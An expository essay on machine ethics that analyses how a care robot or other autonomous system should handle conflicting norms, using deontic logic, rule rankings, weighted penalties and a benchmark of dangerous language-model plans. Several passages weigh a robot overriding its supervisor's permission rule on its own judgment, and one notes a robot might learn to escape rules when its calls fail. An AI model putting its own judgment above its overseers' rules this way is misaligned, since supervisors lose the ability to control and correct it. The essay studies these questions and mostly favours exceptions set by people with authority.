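A robot can easily check whether a state is in a set of forbidden states, but it must also work out whether the state implies a forbidden one. Suppose it plans to leave the pill box on the bedside table, and one forbidden state is that the patient can take a double dose. The box's position is not in the set, but together with facts about the patient's reach and memory, it may imply that the patient can take a double dose.

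The robot needs a reasoning program to find such implications, and the program may never finish. If the planned state implies a forbidden one, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the program can go on drawing conclusions forever in a sufficiently expressive logic. The robot is therefore most likely to get stuck on harmless plans. Scheutz and Malle concluded that it needs a limit on its reasoning, but they did not know how best to set one. With a limit, the search may also stop without an answer. If the robot treats this as permission, it will miss violations that take many steps to prove, and if it treats it as a prohibition, it will refuse harmless chores.

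Designers can avoid endless searches by using a more restricted logic, such as defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions can override a rule. Jahn and colleagues describe defeasible logics as computationally tractable. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic. A theorem prover then determines whether the agent has violated a norm, and if so the agent may receive a punishment during training. But a trained agent that usually avoids violations may still commit one if nothing checks its next action.

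### Deriving the elder-care dilemma

Scheutz and Malle derive the care robot's dilemma in seven lines of deontic logic. In this simplified notation, "give" means giving the patient the painkiller.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not approved → O(not give) | The norm about permission |
| 2 | in pain → O(give) | The norm about pain |
| 3 | not approved | A fact |
| 4 | in pain | An observation |
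| 5 | O(not give) | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 6 | O(give) | Lines 2 and 4 |
| 7 | not possible (give and not give) | Logic |

In line 2, Scheutz and Malle implicitly assume that only the drug can now keep the patient's pain low. If something else would work, the robot's duty to keep the pain low would not require it to give the drug. The robot had just offered one alternative, helping the patient find a more comfortable position.

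Lines 5 and 6 conflict, but they do not yet contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that the contradictory of O(give) is "not O(give)", which differs from O(not give). The robot needs a further principle to derive a contradiction.

One candidate is deontic consistency, O(A) → not O(not A), which holds that the same action cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. Applying it to line 6 gives "not O(not give)", which contradicts line 5.

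Another is the principle that "ought implies can", often credited to Kant. It needs the help of what philosophers call agglomeration, the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The argument then runs:

- O(give and not give), from lines 5 and 6 by agglomeration
- possible (give and not give), because ought implies can
- a contradiction with line 7

Philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas have to reject at least one principle in each argument. Their opponents keep the principles and deny that such dilemmas exist. Roboticists can't rely on that denial, because designers and householders can easily give a robot two norms that conflict. The encyclopedia also describes a compromise, on which the principles hold only in ideal worlds. In the real world, an agent can use them as a reminder to look for a permissible option, though there may be none. A robot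 could use deontic consistency this way, as a signal to start the Action Manager's search for alternatives.

### Does "ought implies can" free the robot?

Scheutz and Malle suggest that "ought implies can" might get the robot out of its dilemma. By this principle, the robot is obligated to obtain permission only if it can. The supervisor is unreachable, so the robot may drop that obligation. They then let it also drop the rule in line 1, which forbids giving the drug without permission. The robot would record this reasoning and use it to justify itself to the supervisor.

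The failed connection excuses the robot from asking, but it doesn't follow that the robot may give the drug. "Ought implies can" cancels only requirements that an agent is unable to meet, and the robot can obey line 1 by leaving the drug where it is. Similarly, someone who can't get a driving licence because the office is closed has no duty to get one that day, but still may not drive.

Applying the principle to the two obligations together doesn't help either. The robot can't both give and withhold the drug, so it can't be required to do both, but the principle doesn't determine which requirement to drop. The robot could just as well be released from the requirement to relieve the pain.

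The word "can" is also a problem. The connection might return in ten minutes, so the robot can obtain permission, but not yet. Or it might have failed because the robot neglected to charge its transmitter. Philosophers distinguish dilemmas that agents cause through their own wrongdoing from those the world imposes on them, but the escape works the same way for both. A robot that learned from experience might discover that it has fewer rules to follow whenever its calls fail.

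A better argument for giving the drug is that the rule about permission presumably exists so that a qualified person can check for risks, and the robot already knows that the drug is appropriate and would have no side effects. That may be a good reason for an exception, but the robot could use it only if it represented the rule's purpose as well as the rule itself.

Alternatively, the supervisor could write the exception in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes norms of this kind, which pair an obligation O(p) with a permission P(not p | q) that applies when the agent can infer q. For the care robot, p would be withholding unapproved drugs. The condition q might be that the pain is severe, the drug is known to be safe for this patient, and the supervisor has not answered for half an hour. The robot would still give the drug, but under conditions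 set by someone with the authority to set them.

### Obligation and prohibition dilemmas

In the derivation, the elder-care case is an obligation dilemma, because the robot ought to give the drug and ought not to give it. It is also a prohibition dilemma, because the duty to give the drug forbids withholding it, so both options are forbidden. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argued that the two types are distinct and that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas.

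Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, distinguishes two senses of "obligatory". An action is weakly obligatory if no alternative is permissible, and strongly obligatory if the action itself is also permissible. Two incompatible actions can't both be strongly obligatory, because each would have to be permissible and also rule the other out. But logic doesn't guarantee that any action is permissible. If a club absolutely forbids its members to break promises, a member who has made two conflicting promises has no permitted option. Vallentyne allows that morality, unlike a club's rules, might always leave a permissible option, but he thinks this needs an argument.

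Designers should expect a robot's norms, like the club's rules, to forbid every action at times. Vallentyne's distinction also helps them avoid a programming error. When every action is forbidden, every action is weakly obligatory, because all its alternatives are forbidden. Software that defined "obligatory" this way would classify both giving and withholding the drug as obligatory, and the robot might do whichever came first. The software must also check whether the action itself is permitted. Standard deontic logic is unsuitable here because one of its principles, which Vallentyne rejects, is that either an action or its omission is permissible.

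A list of forbidden actions can also miss conflicts between duties. Suppose the robot has to turn two patients at eight o'clock but has time for only one. Turning either patient is allowed, so the filter detects no problem unless the list also forbids leaving either patient unturned.

GRACE handles unresolved conflicts by permitting both options. If the patient on the way to the park adds "please do not intervene", the duty to report the risk conflicts with the norm of following the patient's wishes, and neither has priority. The logic module classes both courses as permissible and leaves the choice to the decision module. Philosophers often answer dilemmas in a similar way, by saying that the agent ought to do one or the other. This answer is natural when a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people, since few would say that the rescuer does wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia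 of Philosophy, some philosophers find it less plausible when both options are forbidden. In a robot, it also hides the broken norm, which the robot would need to mention when explaining itself.

### Options nobody has listed

A robot can establish that an action is forbidden by finding one norm that forbids it. To establish that every action is forbidden, it needs a complete list of its options, because a single omission can make the conclusion false. Scheutz's filter checks only the actions that the robot's software already treats as candidates, and in an open world there will be others.

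The care robot might use the patient's landline, ask a neighbour to call the supervisor, or fetch a hot-water bottle. A designer who expected the wireless connection to work may not have included these ordinary options, so the robot can conclude only that it has found no permissible option so far. The Action Manager is therefore right to search for alternatives before considering an override, and its record of the search lets the supervisor judge whether the robot stopped searching too soon. A language model could suggest options that no designer had listed, though the robot would have to check each one against its norms. The robot also can't keep searching indefinitely while the patient is in pain.

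### How the verdict depends on the principle

Even with a complete list, whether anything is permissible depends on the moral principle the robot applies. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) defined six principles in a form that a program can apply to a whole plan, and tried them on two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path.

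| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | no reachable outcome is better | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not prevent any harm in the outcome | No | No |
| Asimovian | no other plan would prevent any harm in the outcome | No | No |
| No instrumental harm | no harm in the outcome is a means to the goal | Yes | No |
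| Double effect | its actions are not bad, its goal is good, no harm is a means to the goal, and good outweighs bad | Yes | No |

The do-no-harm principle always permits doing nothing, since an agent that does nothing causes nothing. The Asimovian principle also forbids allowing avoidable harm, so it permits no plan in either case. Lindner and colleagues thus show formally what happens in Scheutz's sequence when designers forbid inaction.

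The verdicts for the care robot would vary just as much. Suppose its designers count pain as a harm and giving an unapproved drug as bad in itself. The deontological principle then forbids giving the drug. The do-no-harm principle permits either giving or withholding it, since the drug does no harm and the robot did not cause the pain. The Asimovian principle requires the robot to give the drug. If the designers also classify "the patient has had an unapproved drug" as a harm, the Asimovian principle forbids both options. So whether the robot is in a dilemma depends on its principle and on what its designers count as harm.

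The designers must supply these values. Lindner and colleagues entered pushing as bad and pulling as neutral, and the deontological verdicts follow from those entries. They look at whole plans because a step that is bad by itself may be necessary for a better outcome, as when turning a patient hurts briefly but prevents bedsores. But they apply their harm principles only to the final state. A robot could therefore injure a patient and then treat the injury without breaking the do-no-harm principle, unless the designers added a fact recording that the injury had happened. Checking some of the principles also takes a lot of computation.

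Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) argue that a robot should be given several principles instead of having specific actions labelled impermissible. This would at least reveal when a verdict depends on the choice of principle. The robot could also identify what is wrong with a plan. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a program that does this. If a plan has three actions and the last two are bad, the program can explain that the plan is impermissible because the second action is bad. This explanation is correct, but replacing only the second action would still leave the plan impermissible.

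### Dangerous plans from language models

Many robots now get their plans from language models, which may apply no explicit filter. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often such plans are dangerous. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks covering physical dangers and normative ones, such as violations of privacy. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and putting it in a drawer both achieve the goal.

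The model receives a formal description of the task, including the fact that a child is near the table, but not the rule that makes leaving the knife there dangerous. An ordinary program then checks the model's plan and marks it unsafe if the robot performs a dangerous action while the condition attached to that action holds. This is a permissibility filter that depends on the situation, as Scheutz recommended, though the researchers use it only to score the plans.

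Zhang and colleagues gave 1,044 of the harder tasks to 23 models available in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but just over 28 percent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous, compared with more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

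The models' skill at planning was largely separate from their avoidance of danger. Among the 18 open models, the share of tasks with a workable plan ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, while the share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, ranged only from 38 to 57 percent. Across all 23 models, the rate of safe and workable plans was close to the product of these two shares. Larger open models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

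Normative dangers were especially hard to notice. When Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the whole benchmark, normative dangers accounted for 15.7 percent of the tasks in which every model avoided the danger and 42.5 percent of those in which none did. These tasks needed slightly shorter plans on average, so they were not harder to plan. The finding agrees with NormAct, where planners often reached the goal but broke an unstated norm.

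The percentages probably overstate how often the models would choose dangerous plans in ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose the 1,044 tasks for their difficulty. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. A language model wrote the danger conditions. In one task, the robot is supposed to spray cleaning fluid onto a television instead of pouring it onto a rag, although manufacturers generally advise against spraying screens. But real homes contain more distractions than these tasks. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the rate of safe and workable plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models.

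Every task in DESPITE has a safe solution, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognise when no safe solution exists. Researchers could test this by removing the drawer and every other safe place for the knife from the knife task. A model with some grasp of permissibility should then report that it has found no safe plan, or ask for help, instead of leaving the knife beside the child.

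## Choosing when every option is wrong

A filter that rejects every option doesn't help a robot choose among them, because it can't represent one wrong as far worse than another. People make that distinction easily, and most would think it worse to leave someone in agony overnight than to hand over a harmless painkiller without permission. Designers need a way to rank wrongs by severity to answer Scheutz's fifth question, which is how to choose the best of several impermissible actions.

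### What the losing duty leaves behind

Philosophers disagree about whether genuine moral dilemmas exist, a dispute Scheutz avoids. Both sides would normally tell a robot at the bedside to commit the lesser wrong, so the dispute makes little difference to what it should do there. It matters more for what the robot should do afterwards.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argued that moral obligations can genuinely conflict, and that these conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than between beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false, and a person loses nothing worth keeping by giving it up. But a person who satisfies one of two conflicting desires usually still has the other. Williams thought that an unmet obligation also remains, and that the agent may reasonably regret breaking it even after acting for the best. Philosophers now call what is left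 over "moral residue".

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a moral code can produce dilemmas without contradicting itself. Her example was a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but some deals never produce such a pair. Marcus counted rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. She concluded that people should try to arrange their lives so that their obligations don't conflict.

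The opposing view is that one duty always prevails. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that duties such as keeping promises and relieving distress are only "prima facie", meaning that they count in favour of an action but can be outweighed. The agent's actual duty is whatever the weightiest considerations support, so an agent who does it has done nothing wrong. Philosophers who take this view argue that regret doesn't show that an agent did wrong, since a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will also feel terrible.

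The two views suggest different software. If relieving pain is the care robot's only actual duty that morning, its program can treat the rule about permission as outweighed and do nothing further. If Williams is right, the rule stays in force and the robot has broken it, so it owes the supervisor an admission and perhaps an apology. Designers don't have to settle the dispute, though. Ross also thought that someone who justifiably breaks a promise should make it up to the other person, so keeping a record of the broken norm suits both views, and it takes almost no resources.

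A robot's counterpart of regret is harder to design. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses "machine guilt" for an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after doing wrong. This would help a robot that had made a mistake, but not one that had rightly chosen the lesser wrong. If that robot lowered its rating of whichever option it had just chosen, it might keep switching between giving the drug and withholding it. Marcus's advice is more useful here, and would have the robot ask afterwards for a second phone line or for standing permission to give that drug. People may also judge that the robot acted wrongly without blaming it, which is one reason Scheutz and Malle measure blame separately when they study dilemmas.

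### Duties that begin with a breach

Recording the broken rule and telling the supervisor are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because the agent has violated another obligation. They cause trouble for deontic logic, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with four statements:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
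3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic, O(go) and O(go → tell) together imply O(tell), while "not go" and "not go → O(not tell)" imply O(not tell). The man then ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which the logic rules out. Writing both conditionals in the same form doesn't help, because one of them then follows from another statement. If statement 2 becomes "go → O(tell)", it follows from "not go", since a conditional with a false first part is true. If statement 3 becomes O(not go → not tell), it follows from O(go).

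The care robot's case has the same structure. The robot ought not to give an unapproved drug, and it ought to be that if it gives none, it records no dose. If it does give one, it ought to record the dose, because otherwise the supervisor may approve another too soon. A robot that reasoned in standard deontic logic could conclude, even after giving the drug, that it ought not to record the dose.

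Logicians commonly respond with conditional obligations. O(A | B) means that A is true in the best situations where B is true. For example, in the best situations where the robot has given an unapproved drug, the drug is entered on the chart. But this requires ranking imperfect situations from bad to worse, and a plain list of forbidden actions does not provide a ranking.

### Ranking the rules

Designers can get such an ordering by ranking the rules. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, describe an agent and prove that it selects the plan it believes is the most ethical of those available. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by the same group, applies the method to unmanned aircraft.

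The aircraft's agent normally follows plans that already comply with the rules of the air. If it has no such plan, or the plan isn't working, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank that depends on the phase of flight, and a higher number means a worse violation. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If plans tie, it chooses the one with the fewest violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

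In one case, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rejects the field with people because it has the worst single violation. The worst violations at the other two sites tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, so the aircraft lands on the road.

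Dennis and colleagues checked the agent with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system. In their test case, another aircraft keeps approaching and any evasive plan may fail. The agent chose a plan that violated some concern only when every plan it had not yet tried violated something at least as serious. Each check took less than half a minute but covered only 54 states, so it is still unclear how well the method would scale.

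The ranking records whether a plan violates a concern but not by how much. It ranks landing among a hundred people the same as landing near one, and a night of pain the same as a minute of it. All the concerns also apply at once, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after another duty has been breached. The ranking therefore selects the road for the aircraft but creates no new duty to warn drivers once it is there. Designers would have to add that duty separately.

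### Adding up violations

Engineers who plan robots' movements met the same problem in traffic, where a car sometimes has to leave its lane to get past a parked vehicle. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) wrote each rule in linear temporal logic and attached a reward to it. Their planner looks for the course of action with the highest total reward from the rules it satisfies. An earlier method ranked the rules and satisfied as many as possible in that order. Under that method, obeying the third rule counts for nothing if the robot can't obey the second, even when obeying the third would be easy.

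The sum avoids this waste, but it lets several minor rules outweigh a major one. Two rules worth 3 each beat one worth 5. To prevent this, a designer must make each reward larger than all the lesser ones combined. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes specifications that combine the two ideas, with a hierarchy of priorities and a weight for each rule. Planners of this general kind have also run on real vehicles. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), an autonomous golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its lane, although without the safety rules it would have been better to cut across the oncoming lane.

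These planners assume that the robot knows what its actions will lead to. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) deals with uncertain outcomes. A standard approach is to choose the policy most likely to satisfy all the norms. But if no policy can satisfy them all, every policy has a probability of zero, and the robot has no basis for choosing between them, just as when a filter rejects every option. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend a norm for one time step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The robot minimises the expected total penalty, with each step counting for 1 percent less than the one before.

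They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot whose norms had very different weights: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to humans. The robot made these choices:

- **A puddle that would damage it.** The robot waits three steps for the puddle to evaporate, which costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. Vacuuming it would cost 200.
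- **Broken glass, with no way to warn anyone.** The human has a 12.5 percent chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for one step costs 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage, at a cost of 200.
- **Broken glass, with a human on the phone in the other room.** The human is still talking with a probability of 0.8 when the robot arrives, so the interruption costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Never cleaning up the glass costs 100. The total is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass where it is.

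A small change in how much future wrongs count would reverse the last choice. When each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, the penalty for never cleaning up is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If each step counted for only 0.5 percent less, that penalty would be 200 and the total about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass after all, though nothing morally important would have changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

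With the original discount, the weights work almost like a strict ranking. Never cleaning again counts half as much as one step of damage, and damage at every step forever counts for 20,000, half as much as one injury. The robot also weighs probabilities, though. A 1-in-200 chance of injuring someone counts the same as one step of damage, so the robot would accept a slightly smaller risk to a person to protect itself. Many people would object to that. But a robot that ranked injury strictly above everything else might never clean at all, because almost everything it does carries some tiny risk of injury and it would spend its time reducing that risk.

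### Weighing permission against pain

The elder-care case shows the difference between weights and strict rankings. Suppose that breaking the rule about permission carries a penalty of 3, and leaving the patient in pain carries a penalty of 2 per hour. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that the drug works at once. If the supervisor is out of reach for *t* hours, the penalty is 2*t* for withholding the drug and 3 for giving it. A robot that minimises the total penalty gives the drug when *t* is more than 1.5, while a robot that follows a strict ranking makes the same choice however long the supervisor is away.

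| Time until the supervisor is back | Cost of withholding | Cost of giving | Weighted sum | Permission ranked first | Pain relief ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 3 | Withhold | Withhold | Give |
| 1.5 hours | 3 | 3 | Tie | Withhold | Give |
| 2 hours | 4 | 3 | Give | Withhold | Give |
| 12 hours | 24 | 3 | Give | Withhold | Give |

*Feats without Heroes* (2016) describes a version of the case that falls in the third row. A physician has left for a family emergency and will be back in two hours. She has told the robot that an early dose wouldn't hurt the patient, but she hasn't authorised anyone to give it. The article suggests that relieving agony may outweigh the protocol. With these weights, the sum also favours giving the dose, though only by one point.

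In Scheutz's original case, the robot doesn't know when the connection will return. It could wait an hour and a half and then give the drug. If the supervisor answers before then, waiting was the best choice. If not, the robot has incurred a penalty of 3 for the pain and 3 for the breach, twice the penalty for giving the drug immediately. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair without knowing how long the season will last. Waiting until the two penalties are equal guarantees that the total is never more than double that of the best choice in hindsight. The guarantee is less reassuring when a patient has to suffer for an hour and a half first. If the robot has good reason to expect a long outage, it should give the drug at once.

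The weighted sum handles this case better than either ranking because it responds to how long the pain lasts, and it would also respond to how severe the pain is. If pain were weighted at 10 per hour, the robot would give the drug when it expected a wait of more than 18 minutes. But a robot using the same arithmetic would leave Jones under the transmitter equipment if enough people were watching the football. One compromise is to split the norm about pain, ranking severe pain above permission and mild pain below it. The robot would then medicate for agony but not for a headache, however long it lasted. Its designers would have to decide where severe pain begins, and two patients with almost identical pain on either side of that line would get different treatment.

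### Violations that nobody has compared

All these methods assume that someone has compared every pair of norms. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, which describes the rulebooks they developed for the self-driving cars of Aptiv's company nuTonomy. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, which is 0 if the outcome complies and higher for more serious violations. A rule about collisions, for example, might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car still has to choose the least bad option when all of them are terrible.

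Two rules in a rulebook can be ranked, equal or unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Designers may merge equal rules into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can combine strict priorities with weights. If two rules are unranked and each favours a different outcome, the outcomes may be incomparable.

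If the care robot's rulebook didn't rank permission against pain, giving the drug and withholding it would be incomparable, whether the wait was ten minutes or ten hours. They would not be tied, because a small improvement to either of two tied options should settle the choice, and a slightly shorter wait would leave these two still incomparable. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this effect of small improvements as a test for incommensurable values.

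Censi and colleagues consider the gaps useful because manufacturers can then decide details that the specification does not need to settle. Engineers add priorities until the planner has a complete order. This makes sense when a car must choose between passing close to an obstacle and crossing a lane line. It works less well for pain and permission, where a gap would more likely mean that people disagree than that they have no preference.

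Gaps can also appear by accident. Dennis and colleagues give the example of two overlapping contexts. In one, harm A is less serious than harm B, and in the other, harm A is less serious than harm C. An agent in both contexts can't compare B with C. If it can't ask anyone, it could prefer whichever option is easier to reverse. For the care robot, this favours waiting, because it can still give the drug later but can't take it back once the patient has swallowed it. However, waiting isn't fully reversible either, since the robot can't undo an hour of agony.

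### Letting one norm override another

Designers can also have the robot use general principles, instead of a fixed ranking, to work out which norm gives way. Researchers commonly use three principles from law, which favour the more specific norm, the more recent norm, or the norm from the higher authority. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, build the recency principle into a defeasible deontic logic. If someone says "You must help cook on Monday" and later "You cannot help cook in the morning", the program concludes that helping on Monday morning is forbidden. They prove that the logic always resolves direct conflicts of this kind in favour of the later statement.

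They also argue that some norms only appear to conflict. Suppose someone must cook on Monday but helping to cook is optional. Both norms can stand, because an obligation to cook doesn't require any particular way of cooking. The more specific norm therefore doesn't have to override the general one. Prohibitions do apply to every specific way of doing something, so a ban on cooking also bans helping to cook.

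By this reasoning, the care robot's two norms conflict only because nothing except the drug will relieve the pain that morning. If someone adds that fact, the program can find the conflict, but it then follows whichever norm came last, even though their order has no bearing on what the robot should do. Recency is a good guide when one person has changed their mind, but here two people disagree, and the patient's request will almost always be more recent than the supervisor's rule.

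*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) leaves the choice of principle to the designers. Its method looks for a set of norms that do not conflict and that includes the most important and relevant ones possible under the policy they choose.

### Who decides the order

Censi and colleagues thought engineers should not set the most important priorities. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and considered every other priority open for discussion. They wanted national and global regulations, developed after informed public debate, to settle the rules about safety and liability.

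In one of their experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and can't avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to brake. When the rulebook treats collisions that are the car's own fault as worse than those others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, crashing at a higher speed than if it had swerved. A manufacturer has an interest in that ranking, but the people in the other vehicle might prefer a different one.

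Fewer people have to agree about a care robot, but the same problem arises. The supervisor knows the purpose of the permission rule, and the patient knows how bad the pain is. If the supervisor writes exceptions to the rule in advance, the patient could help set them by deciding, while free of pain, how much suffering would justify breaking it. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes a configurable order of priorities with explanations of how it resolved each conflict, which would help both of them check the result.

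But agreement on values is not enough. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home meant to evacuate its occupants in a fire. It used the principle of double effect, which forbids using anything bad as a means to a good end. The designers gave the occupants' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. At night, people could not see to leave unless the house turned on the lights. Turning them on counted as a bad means to a good end, so the house did not evacuate anyone.

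Most people would have approved those two numbers, but the principle combined them badly, and the researchers who built the system could not agree on a satisfactory solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on. They recommend testing such systems on specific scenarios with a known right answer, for example by checking that the house always evacuates when there is a fire. Designers could test the care robot in the same way on cases that its supervisor and patient find easy.

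### How people settle such conflicts

People seem to weigh values against each other more than they rank them strictly. Ricardo Guzmán, Leda Cosmides and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 that participants often compromise when a dilemma allows it. Participants could choose to sacrifice an intermediate number of lives to save others, and the researchers varied how many lives had to be sacrificed for each one saved. Participants' judgments responded to this tradeoff and were consistent enough to satisfy economists' tests of rational choice.

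A simple weighted sum does not reproduce this behaviour. Suppose the care robot could give a fraction *x* of the dose, and that the breach and the relief were both proportional to *x*. The total penalty would be 3*x* + 2*t*(1 − *x*), which is lowest at no dose or a full one, except in a tie. To prefer half a dose, the robot would need penalties that rise faster than in proportion, so that relieving the last part of the pain mattered less than relieving the first.

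People agree more about which sacrifices are worse than about which are acceptable. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, asked about three ways of sacrificing one person to save several. The order of acceptability was the same in every country, but the share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. Professional philosophers are divided too. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 22 percent favoured pushing the man off the footbridge and 56 percent opposed it.

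These cases involve killing, so they are weak evidence about painkillers. But if the pattern holds, designers could build a widely shared ordering into every care robot and let each hospital or household set the thresholds.

### What a robot should do and a person should not

Using human judgments as a guide assumes that a robot should do what a person in its place should do. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reject this in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017). They argue that duties and prohibitions apply only to agents, and that robots are not agents in the relevant sense. What a robot does can still have better or worse results, so they conclude that robots should act as consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, even if consequentialism is the wrong theory for people. In their view, a robot on the footbridge should push the man, although it might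 be wrong for a human bystander to do so.

The argument is strongest if prohibitions exist to keep agents from becoming killers or liars, and weaker if they exist to protect victims. The man on the footbridge has a right not to be used to stop the trolley, and he could reasonably claim it against a machine as well. The robot's designers are also agents, and they decided in advance that it would push him. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves partly accept this last point. They argue that it is sometimes wrong to create robots that act as consequentialists, and that under some kinds of uncertainty people may, or even must, build robots that follow a moral view they themselves think is false.

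*Feats without Heroes* argues, less controversially, that robots may fulfil norms in ways nobody would expect of a person. If a child runs into the road, a repair robot could stop an oncoming car with its body. A human worker who did that would be a hero, and one with a family might have been wrong to do it. For a robot with no family and no fear of death, it could simply be the correct action.

If only results matter for the care robot, the rule about permission has no weight of its own, and the penalty of 3 has to reflect the harm that unapproved doses cause. That harm could be considerable, because identical software might make the same choice in ten thousand homes. If its information about the drug were wrong in one home in a thousand, ten patients would receive a drug that could hurt them. A nurse who breaks the rule once puts only one patient at risk.

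## Putting moral values into a robot's cost calculations

The penalties in the elder-care example all represented moral wrongs. A robot also has to account for energy, time and wear on its motors, which matter to its owner but usually have no moral importance in themselves. Scheutz's sixth question is how to add moral values to a calculation that already includes these costs.

Planners commonly compare actions by their expected utility. Each possible outcome O gets a number u(O), and the expected utility of an action A is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the robot does A:

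EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

The robot takes the action with the highest total, or the lowest if the numbers stand for costs.

### Energy against a life

Scheutz describes a robot that finds a severely wounded person and can either carry the person to hospital or call for help and wait. Its calculation includes a moral cost for each action. If carrying the person takes little energy, the robot does so. If it takes a lot, the robot calls and waits, although the moral costs are the same in both cases. Scheutz finds it intuitive that no energy cost should lead the robot to risk the person's death.

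Some invented numbers make the difficulty clear. Suppose that carrying costs 40 units of energy and leaves a 5 percent risk of death, while calling costs 5 units and leaves a 30 percent risk. If the designers give a death the weight W, the expected costs are:

- carrying: 40 + 0.05W
- calling: 5 + 0.30W

Carrying has a lower cost than calling only if 0.25W is more than 35, so the weight W must be above 140. If W is 100, carrying has a cost of 45 and calling a cost of 35, so the robot calls and leaves the person waiting.

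If the designers raised the weight to 1,000, the robot would carry the person at a cost of 40, but not at a cost above 255. A large enough ordinary cost will override any finite weight. The weight also determines how much risk the robot would accept to save energy. To save 35 units, it would accept an extra 3.5 percent risk of death at a weight of 1,000, and an extra 0.0035 percent at a weight of a million.

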